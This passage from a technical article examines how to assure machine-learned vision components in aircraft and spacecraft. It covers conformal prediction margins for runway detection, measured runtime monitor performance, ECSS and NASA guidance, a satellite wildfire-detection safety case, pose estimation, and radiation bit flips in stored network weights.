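Suppose a network draws a box around the runway, and a later stage needs the box to contain the whole runway. The team runs the network on n calibration images that it did not use for training. For the left side of each box, it records how many pixels of the runway stick out, with a negative number if there is room to spare. It then chooses an error level a, sorts the n numbers from smallest to largest, and takes the one in position

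k = (1 − a)(n + 1), rounded up

With 99 images and an error level of 0.1, k is 90. If the 90th number is 12 pixels, the system moves the left side of every new box outwards by 12 pixels. The guarantee is that

P(the runway stays within the left side) ≥ 1 − a

If the new image is the same kind of image as the 99 others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90.

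Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) applied the method to two networks, using the LARD images, in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*. They allowed each of a box's four sides an error level of a/4, which keeps the total risk at or below a. With a set to 0.3, at least 70% of the enlarged boxes should contain the whole runway, and in the tests 73.9% to 77.1% did. The researchers attribute the excess to this cautious division of the risk. The boxes grew by an average of 7 to 12 pixels per side, depending on the network and on whether the margin was a fixed number of pixels or a percentage of the box.

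In the same experiment, one network scored 96.9% on average precision, a standard measure of accuracy that counts a box as correct if it overlaps the runway sufficiently. The score fell to 0.8% when a box also had to contain the whole runway, and adding the conformal margins raised it to 56.9%. A team that specified only the standard measure could therefore approve a network that nearly always cuts off part of the runway.

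An error level of 0.3 is useful for comparing methods, but far too high for an aircraft. Like testing, the method needs a lot of data when a is small. If k is larger than n, the calibration set contains no number in that position, and the only safe margin is the whole image. To avoid this, n has to be at least 1/a − 1. An error level of 10⁻⁵ therefore requires about 100,000 calibration images for a single side, or 400,000 when the error level is split equally among the four sides. Even if Zouzou and colleagues had used all 2,315 images in their test set for calibration, the lowest error level they could have guaranteed for a whole box would have been about 1 in 580.

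This minimum gives little confidence in the particular margin that the team installs, because the guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets. With 1/a independent images, the margin is the largest error among them. There is a 37% chance that the calibration images were too easy and that errors will exceed the margin with a probability higher than a. To be 95% confident that this probability is no higher than a, the team needs 3/a images, the same formula as for failure-free testing.

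The guarantee is also an average over new images. If 90% of landings are in clear air and 10% in fog, the system's predicted region can contain the runway in 96% of clear images and only 36% of foggy ones and still reach 90% overall. The team can calibrate separately for fog, but that calibration needs enough foggy images of its own.

Finally, the calibration images and the new ones have to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. A new kind of camera or an airport unlike those in the calibration set breaks this condition, and so do consecutive frames from one approach, because their errors are related. The method also cannot help when the network finds no runway, because there is no box to enlarge. Conformal prediction can set a well-founded margin for everyday errors, but it does not protect against the unfamiliar conditions in which a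 monitor is most needed.

### Three kinds of monitor compared

The best available measurement of m for a landing camera comes from Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*. They built three monitors for a small network that finds the runway:

- The operating-conditions monitor uses other sensors to check that the aircraft is where an approaching aircraft should be, for example within 3 nautical miles of the runway and less than 4 degrees to either side.
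- The image monitor measures each picture's brightness, colour saturation, amount of detail and number of edges. It rejects a picture if any of these is extreme compared with the training images.
- The network monitor compares the numbers in the network's last layer with those from training images on which it was correct.

Dario and colleagues tested the monitors on 2,212 synthetic LARD images of 79 runways that were not in the training data. Valentin and colleagues divided their images at random, so pictures of the same runway could appear in both training and validation, which tends to make results look better than they would be at a new airport. Dario and colleagues also used a strict standard for the network, counting an image as wrong unless the predicted and true boxes overlapped by at least 70%. By this standard, 20.2% of images were wrong. The table restates the published results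 as shares of the wrong and correct images.

| Monitor | Wrong images rejected | Correct images rejected | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Image | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Network | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

With all three monitors, the share of all images that are wrong and pass unnoticed falls from 20.2% to 10.5%, so m is 0.52. That nearly halves the hazard if every rejection leads to a safe go-around. If the system instead discards the rejected image and waits for the next one, the last column matters more, and it improves only slightly. The first two monitors reject correct images almost as often as wrong ones. The network monitor alone achieves most of the improvement in the last column while rejecting about 10% of all images, compared with about 41% for all three.

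Dario and colleagues stress that the monitors complement each other, and their data support this. If the three monitors missed errors independently, 49% of errors would get past all of them, close to the 52% measured. Each monitor is weak, however, missing about four errors in five.

The researchers then degraded the images artificially. In dense fog, the image monitor rejected 96% of the wrong images, but also 94% of the correct ones. It detects fog rather than errors, which is acceptable if fog is rare and the aircraft can go elsewhere. In light fog, it rejected 37% of the wrong images and 41% of the correct ones, so rejecting images at random would have done slightly better.

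Moderate blur, like the view through frosted glass, was more dangerous. It raised the network's error rate from 20.2% to 38.6%. The image and network monitors together missed 71% of these errors, compared with 65% on the original images. Undetected errors therefore rose from 13.1% to 27.5% of all images. If the miss rate had stayed at 65%, they would have risen to 25%, so most of the increase came from the network making more errors and a smaller part from the monitors missing a larger share of them.

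Dario and colleagues conclude that their monitors reject too many good images for a safety-critical system. They chose simple monitors to illustrate the categories, and better ones may well exist. Their network was also small. The probability of missing a failure on one image does not directly give the probability for a whole landing, because errors persist from frame to frame. But if a monitor also missed 52% of failures on landings, and the switch and backup were perfect, the system would meet the limit of 10⁻⁵ only if the network failed on no more than about 2 landings in 100,000. Demonstrating that by testing would take about 150,000 landings without a failure, half as many as with no monitor.

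## How does the argument change for spacecraft?

A monitor can trigger a go-around because an airliner can usually try the landing again. A lunar lander gets one attempt, so its engineers cannot rely on much of the evidence that supports an aircraft's safety case.

Many spacecraft are one of a kind, so there is no fleet whose landings could be used to estimate a failure rate. Before launch, engineers have few or no images from the place where the learned component will operate. After launch, they can update the software but can rarely replace hardware. But the failure of an uncrewed spacecraft usually ends the mission without killing anyone, so engineers can accept a much higher failure probability.

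Suppose a lander's managers accept a 5% chance of losing it and allot a tenth of that, 0.5%, to the network that measures its height. By the formula 3/T, 600 simulated landings without a failure would support that figure at 95% confidence. As with aircraft, the simulator is the weak point. If the engineers think there is a 10% chance that it omits something that would make the network fail on one landing in five, this adds 2% to the estimated chance of failure, four times the allotted figure. Real landings can't reduce that doubt in time, because the first one is the mission itself.

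### Categories A to D

European space projects follow standards from ECSS, a cooperation between the European Space Agency (ESA), national agencies and industry. ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024) grades learned software in the same way as any other, by the severity of what its failure could cause:

| Severity | Examples | Software category | Category with a compensating provision |
|---|---|---|---|
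| Catastrophic | Loss of life, loss of a crewed craft | A | B |
| Critical | Loss of the mission, temporarily disabling injury | B | C |
| Major | Major degradation of the mission | C | D |
| Minor | Minor degradation of the mission | D | D |

A compensating provision is hardware, an operating procedure or other software that prevents the consequence of a failure. If the provision is software, it takes the higher category. For example, a network that steers a docking, where a collision would be catastrophic, can be category B if conventional category A software guards against a collision.

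The ECSS software categories use letters, as aviation's levels do, but the two scales do not match. The loss of an airliner is catastrophic and calls for level A, while the crash of an uncrewed lunar lander would probably be classed as critical under ECSS, which leads to category B or C. The ECSS table also gives no maximum probability for any class. The handbook covers learned software in categories B, C and D, whereas EASA will at first cover it only up to level C.

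NASA's *Artificial Intelligence And Software Assurance* recommends that, until agency policy changes, projects avoid safety-critical uses of AI unless the appropriate authority has approved a documented safety case and risk controls.

### Does either accept a failure rate?

Neither organisation offers a failure rate that a learned component may claim. ECSS puts probabilistic assessment first in its list of main challenges. It cites the aircraft limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour and explains that safety engineers and machine-learning specialists often define the same statistical concepts differently. It does give a rule of thumb for classifiers, based on the F1 score:

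F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of reported targets that are real, and recall is the share of real targets that the network reports. ECSS considers a combined score above 0.9 very good and advises discarding networks below 0.8, but says the acceptable score depends heavily on the application. A network with precision and recall of 0.9 scores 0.9 and still misses one target in ten, so the score cannot replace a safety requirement.

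For rare failures, ECSS points to statistical testing, including subset simulation. To apply it to the lander, a team could simulate 1,000 descents, keep the 100 with the largest height errors, generate new descents that resemble those, and repeat the process until the errors reach a dangerous size. Each round reaches events about ten times rarer, so six rounds can estimate a probability of one in a million with about 5,500 simulations, compared with three million for plain testing. But the method relies on errors growing gradually towards failure. If the network fails abruptly on one isolated kind of image, the search may never find that failure.

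ECSS also recommends measuring how many neurons the tests activate, as a proxy for how effective the tests are. Experiments give little support for using neuron coverage this way. A better reason to use coverage tools is that teams often have to compress a network to fit a spacecraft's computer, and some of these tools can find inputs for which the original and compressed networks give different outputs.

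NASA comes closer to a quantified claim by expecting each project to define "probabilistic acceptance thresholds" before deployment, though it lets the project choose the values. A team could require, for example, that a network miss no more than one docking marker in 1,000. NASA also states that code coverage does not apply to neural networks, and expects the team to show that each part of the network affects the output. This resembles the purpose of MC/DC, but it does not show that the effect is correct.

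In the same guidance, NASA says that nobody has a provable way to certify machine learning for safety-critical roles, but it allows a project to use AI as safety-critical code if the project has developed and vetted a plan. Both can be true only if the safety case relies on more than the network, which is why NASA also asks for human oversight and runtime safeguards.

European guidance may become firmer. A handbook only supports the standards, but the document chart in ECSS (2025) lists a standard for machine-learning software, ECSS-E-ST-40-02C, and marks it "N", apparently for "new". ESA also has a project to write guidelines for checking learned software and hopes this will lead to an extension of the handbook.

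### Reliability with a stated confidence

Launch regulators already use the kind of statistical claim that a learned component needs. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires a US flight termination system, which ends the flight of a rocket that strays off course, to have a predicted reliability of 0.999 at 95% confidence. A run of 2,995 trials without a failure would show this.

A reliability of 0.999 can be enough because the system rarely has to act. If one rocket in 20 strayed, the system would fail when needed on about one launch in 20,000. A 0.999 requirement is also far easier to test than a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

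But the rule calls for an analysis, in which engineers can combine test results for separate parts. Suppose either of two identical units can terminate the flight on its own. If their failures are independent, each needs a reliability of only about 0.97, which engineers can show with about 100 trials without a failure. They could not use this method for two copies of a network, because the copies' failures are not independent.

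The FAA's *Computing System Safety* (2021) tells launch operators to set safety requirements for each computing item according to its criticality and then follow a development process. So launch practice, like aviation, uses a reliability figure for equipment and, for software, a development process whose rigour depends on criticality.

The newer US launch rules cover highly reliable flight safety systems in a separate section. For most other safety-critical systems, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Safety-critical system design, test, and documentation* requires a design in which no credible fault increases the risk to the public, unless the operator shows that a hazard from the system is extremely remote. A network's known tendency to misread some images would surely count as a credible fault, so an operator would have to contain the network's errors or show that any resulting hazard is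 extremely remote.

A mission's risk assessment can still include a learned component's failures if engineers weight the failure probability in each condition by how often that condition occurs, as they would for fog on an aircraft's approach. On a spacecraft, the conditions include failures of other components. Suppose a docking network fails on one approach in 2,000 when everything else works. On one approach in 500, a thruster sticks and makes the craft tumble, and the network, which was not trained on such views, then fails half the time. The stuck thruster adds 10⁻³ to the failure probability per approach, twice the contribution from normal approaches.

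### A safety cage for a landing

ECSS relies mainly on what it calls a safety cage, a form of the runtime assurance used in aircraft. Rules in conventional software or hardware block the network's output, or act on the spacecraft, before it can reach a catastrophic state. The team identifies what the cage must prevent by doing a failure modes and effects analysis, in which they work out what happens if each function does nothing, gives a wrong answer, or acts at the wrong time.

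One of the handbook's examples is a network that estimates a lander's height above the Moon so that the engine fires at the right moment. A lander that descends at 50 metres per second and can slow by 2 metres per second every second needs 625 metres to stop. If the estimate is 100 metres too high, the engine fires 100 metres too late and the lander hits the ground at 20 metres per second, which destroys the mission. If the estimate is 100 metres too low, the lander stops 100 metres above the ground and can still land if it has enough fuel in reserve for the rest of the descent.

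ECSS proposes extra sensors and a conventional program that estimates the height in parallel. The cage compares the two estimates and checks whether the incoming data resemble the training data. As the lander nears the ground, the cage gives more weight to the conventional estimate, which is less precise but more predictable. This arrangement is sensible, but if the cage overrides the network in the most dangerous part of the descent, the network's benefit has to come earlier, for instance by saving fuel.

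The ECSS handbook advises, "Do not mitigate ML with more ML". It recommends that one learned component never serve as the compensating provision for another, because both may fail for the same reason. Bloomfield and Rushby are less strict and allow a learned guard if something simpler guards it in turn. The runway sign classifier, with its two networks on one camera, would not meet the ECSS recommendation.

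### A satellite that looks for wildfires

*Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection* (Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues, 2023) presents the fullest published safety case for a learned component on a spacecraft. The component is a network that finds fires in satellite images, and its failure would harm people on the ground. The safety case follows the six AMLAS stages. The team, from the University of York and the Scottish space company Craft Prospect, describes it as the first fully developed safety case for a learned component.

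In the design, eight small satellites photograph the ground every five seconds. A full image is 20.4 megabytes and a text alert is 5 kilobytes. Over the assumed radio link, a satellite needs eight minutes to send 30 images but 0.12 seconds to send 30 alerts. The network therefore has to decide on board whether to send an alert, before anyone on the ground has seen the image.

The team identified two hazards: the emergency services miss a fire, or they go to a fire that does not exist. It derived four requirements for the whole system and passed three of them on to the network:

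| Requirement for the system | Requirement for the network |
|---|---|
| Locate a fire to within 200 metres | Mark no point 6 or more pixels (180 metres) outside the real fire |
| Identify 95% of the active fires in the images | Detect 95% of real fires above a set intensity |
| Give no more false alerts than the current service, 52 a month | Report fires in no more than 52 fire-free images a month |
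| Inform the emergency services within 3 hours | None, since the time depends on the orbits and the radio link |

The network also has to meet these requirements in every kind of land, cloud, season and daylight within its scope. The numbers come from FIRMS, NASA's existing fire service, which gives the case a clear benchmark, but the comparison for false alerts is too lenient. FIRMS reports about 5,000 fires a month across the United States, and 52 of them, about 1%, are false. The satellites were meant to watch Oregon, and if Oregon had a tenth of the country's fires, the same 52 false alerts would be about 10% of the total.

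Hawkins and colleagues trained the network on images of South America taken in 2018 by another satellite, Landsat-8, because the planned satellite was not yet in orbit. Landsat-8's pixels are 30 metres wide, while the planned camera's published image size and ground coverage imply pixels of about 12 to 15 metres. In service, a fire would therefore span roughly twice as many pixels across, unless the software resizes the images first. The data requirements include a representative resolution, but in their evaluation Hawkins and colleagues call the images equivalent without discussing this difference.

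### How strong is the wildfire evidence?

In the developers' own test, the network missed the fire in 8 of 1,000 small image tiles and gave no false alarms. The result for missed fires is convincing if the tiles are representative, because the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is about 1.4% of all tiles. The miss rate among tiles with fire may be higher, since some tiles may have contained no fire, but it would exceed 5% only if fewer than 160 tiles contained fire.

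The result for false alarms is much weaker. The test produced no false alarms in 1,000 tiles, which shows only that the rate is below about 3 in 1,000. One satellite image contains about 1,450 such tiles, so at that upper limit nearly every image would contain a false alarm, and the monthly allowance would run out in less than five minutes of flight over Oregon. The true rate is probably far lower, but this test cannot show that.

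The scoring also hides small false alarms. The developers counted a false positive only if the overlap between the true and predicted fire-free areas fell below 0.99. A tile has 2,304 pixels, so the network could mark 23 pixels (about 2 hectares) of unburnt ground as fire without this being counted as a false positive. The requirements cover real fires as small as a single pixel.

People from another organisation then chose test images from New Zealand, North Dakota, Tokyo, New England and the Canadian prairies. This independent testing revealed that the network failed on every urban image, with many false detections, and that on one other image it put the fire in the wrong place for reasons the team could not explain. The training data probably contributed to the urban failures, because Hawkins and colleagues had already warned that their automatic labels may mark intense heat in a city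 as fire. They rightly propose to record urban areas as a limitation of use, but the system then needs a reliable way to suppress alerts over towns.

These test images also had a gap, because they showed only fires less than 30 metres or more than 100 metres across. The network's scope excludes fires under 30 metres but includes most sizes between 30 and 100 metres. The independent test therefore did not measure how the network performs on an ordinary fire 60 metres wide.

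Finally, the team ran the network on satellite hardware with recorded images of Oregon. It had meant to check the 921 detections against FIRMS, but the two satellites had passed over at different times. People judged the pictures by eye instead, using three standards of strictness:

| Standard | Fires missed | False detections | False share of detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | 0 | 0 | 0% |
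| Moderate | 4 | 27 | 2.9% |
| Critical | 7 | 96 | 10.4% |

The system meets the requirement to find 95% of fires under all three, but whether it meets the limit on false alerts depends on the judge. Hawkins and colleagues say that the critical count "marginally missed" the limit of 52, but that count was 96, nearly double the limit. The limit also applies to a month, while the test simulated individual passes. If all the detections came from one pass, as the description suggests, even the moderate count would use up the month's allowance in two passes.

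A confidence interval would not settle this, because the main uncertainty is which detections were right. The team has published no confidence limits for any of its results, and the detector had not flown when the paper appeared. The case is valuable mainly because it sets out the requirements, data and test results in enough detail for an outsider to find these problems.

### Estimating the pose of another spacecraft

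A spacecraft that docks with another, or removes a dead satellite from orbit, must know the target's pose (its position and attitude relative to the camera). A network can estimate both from an image. ESA chose vision-based navigation as one of three test cases for its guidelines, along with finding faults in satellite telemetry and observing the Earth.

The same error in the image matters more at a distance. A camera that sees a target W metres wide as w pixels wide can calculate the distance as

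distance = f × W / w

where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. If f is 1,000 and the target is 1 metre wide, it fills 100 pixels at 10 metres and 10 pixels at 100 metres. An error of 2 pixels shifts the first estimate by about 0.2 metres and the second by 17 to 25 metres. Errors in attitude matter more close in. If a docking port sits 2 metres from the target's centre, an attitude error of 5 degrees misplaces it by about 17 centimetres. A requirement for pose therefore has to give limits for each distance, not an average over the whole approach.

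Teams rarely have photographs of the target in orbit, so they train the network on synthetic images rendered from a computer model. Networks trained this way tend to lose accuracy on real images. Sunlight in space casts black shadows and reflects brightly off foil. A shadow that hides half the target can make it look half as wide and therefore twice as far away. NASA warns generally about evidence from networks trained on simulations, because such a network is a model of a model, and the errors of both add up.

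The loss of accuracy limits what a large synthetic test can prove. For example, a network's error might be too large on 1% of 10,000 synthetic images and on 30 of 300 photographs of a mock-up under realistic lamps. The synthetic result has the narrower confidence interval, but the engineers should base their claim on the photographs, which give an upper limit of about 13% for the failure rate. Pooling the two sets would give 1.3% and hide the higher failure rate on the photographs. Even the photographs leave some doubt, since a new mock-up may lack the scratches and faded foil of a satellite that has spent ten years in orbit.

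A safety cage can catch some of these errors. ECSS's rendezvous example, where a collision would be catastrophic, uses a Kalman filter to check the network's distance estimates. The filter is a conventional algorithm that predicts the next measurement from earlier ones and the laws of motion. If the craft is 10 metres away and approaching at 0.1 metres per second, the filter predicts a distance of about 9.9 metres one second later. An estimate of 20 metres falls far outside the filter's bounds, and the craft can switch to other sensors or move away.

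The filter is less effective against an error that grows slowly. If the estimate drifts by 1 centimetre each second, every reading looks plausible, and a filter whose only input is the network will follow the drift. After 100 seconds, the craft is a metre closer than estimated. An independent measurement, such as one from a laser rangefinder, would reveal the error.

### Radiation and stored weights

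In space, a charged particle can flip a bit in a computer's memory from 0 to 1 or back, an event that engineers call a single event upset. The damage to a network depends on the bit and on how the computer stores the weight. Here is what can happen to a weight of 0.5:

| Bit that flips | 32-bit floating-point number | 8-bit number covering −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.50000006 | 0.508 |
| Sign | −0.5 | −0.5 |
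| Highest bit of the exponent | 1.7 × 10³⁸ | Has no exponent |

The huge value in the last row would swamp every other number in its layer. In the 8-bit format, one bit flip can change a weight by at most 1, so rounding the weights to that format limits the harm from radiation, though it slightly reduces accuracy.

Unlike a network's ordinary mistakes, bit flips are random hardware events with a rate that engineers can measure, so they enter a fault tree in the usual way:

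dangerous flips per hour = number of bits × flips per bit per hour × share of flips that are dangerous

Suppose a network has a million 8-bit weights in memory, and each bit flips with a probability of 10⁻⁷ per day, a figure invented for this example. On average, 0.8 bits flip each day. To estimate what share of these flips is dangerous, engineers flip randomly chosen bits on purpose and run the network on test images. If 20 of 10,000 flips cause a dangerous error, the share is 0.2% and the rate of dangerous errors is about 7 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. ECSS suggests using "bit-flip attacks" for such tests. An attacker would pick the most damaging bits, which helps find the worst case, but the rate for a fault tree has to come from randomly chosen bits.

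A flipped weight stays wrong until something corrects it, so the risk grows with the time since the last reload. If the computer loaded the weights 30 days before a docking, about 24 flips will have accumulated by then, with a 5% chance that at least one is dangerous. If it reloads them from a protected copy just before a two-hour approach, the chance falls to about 1 in 7,500.

Error-correcting memory gives better protection still. A common scheme adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data and can repair any single flip in the resulting group of 72 bits. If the memory is repaired every hour, an uncorrectable error occurs only when at least two bits in the same group flip within that hour. For this network, the probability of this is about 6 × 10⁻⁹ per hour if the flips are independent. However, one particle can flip several neighbouring bits, so designers keep the bits of each group apart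 on the chip. They also have to protect the processor, because a flip there can spoil a calculation even when all the weights are correct.

ECSS mentions voting systems and ensembles, which combine several networks, as further protections. If a spacecraft runs three identical copies of a network, two can outvote a third that radiation has damaged, since a particle is unlikely to damage two copies in the same way. The copies do not protect against the network's own errors, which all three share, so the fault tree needs a separate entry for those errors, and engineers may take credit for the copies only in the radiation entry.

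### After launch

ECSS reported in 2024 that European missions used AI mainly on the ground and that the first flight tests had taken place. It described NASA's Perseverance rover, which relies heavily on AI, as more advanced. Flight evidence will remain harder to collect than in aviation because onboard memory is limited and sending data to Earth is expensive. ECSS advises teams to decide early in the design which measurements to record, such as invalid outputs and how close the network came to the limits of its safety cage.

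Conditions also change during a mission. An ageing camera may produce darker images than the training data contains, or a failed engine may make the craft respond differently to commands. ECSS recommends that engineers retrain the network on the ground and be able to upload new weights securely. The new version can first run in shadow mode beside the old one, or handle a small share of the cases. The operator of eight wildfire satellites could try it on one of them. A lander on its way to the Moon has no spare craft and no earlier landings to replay, so its engineers have to rely on tests they can run on Earth.
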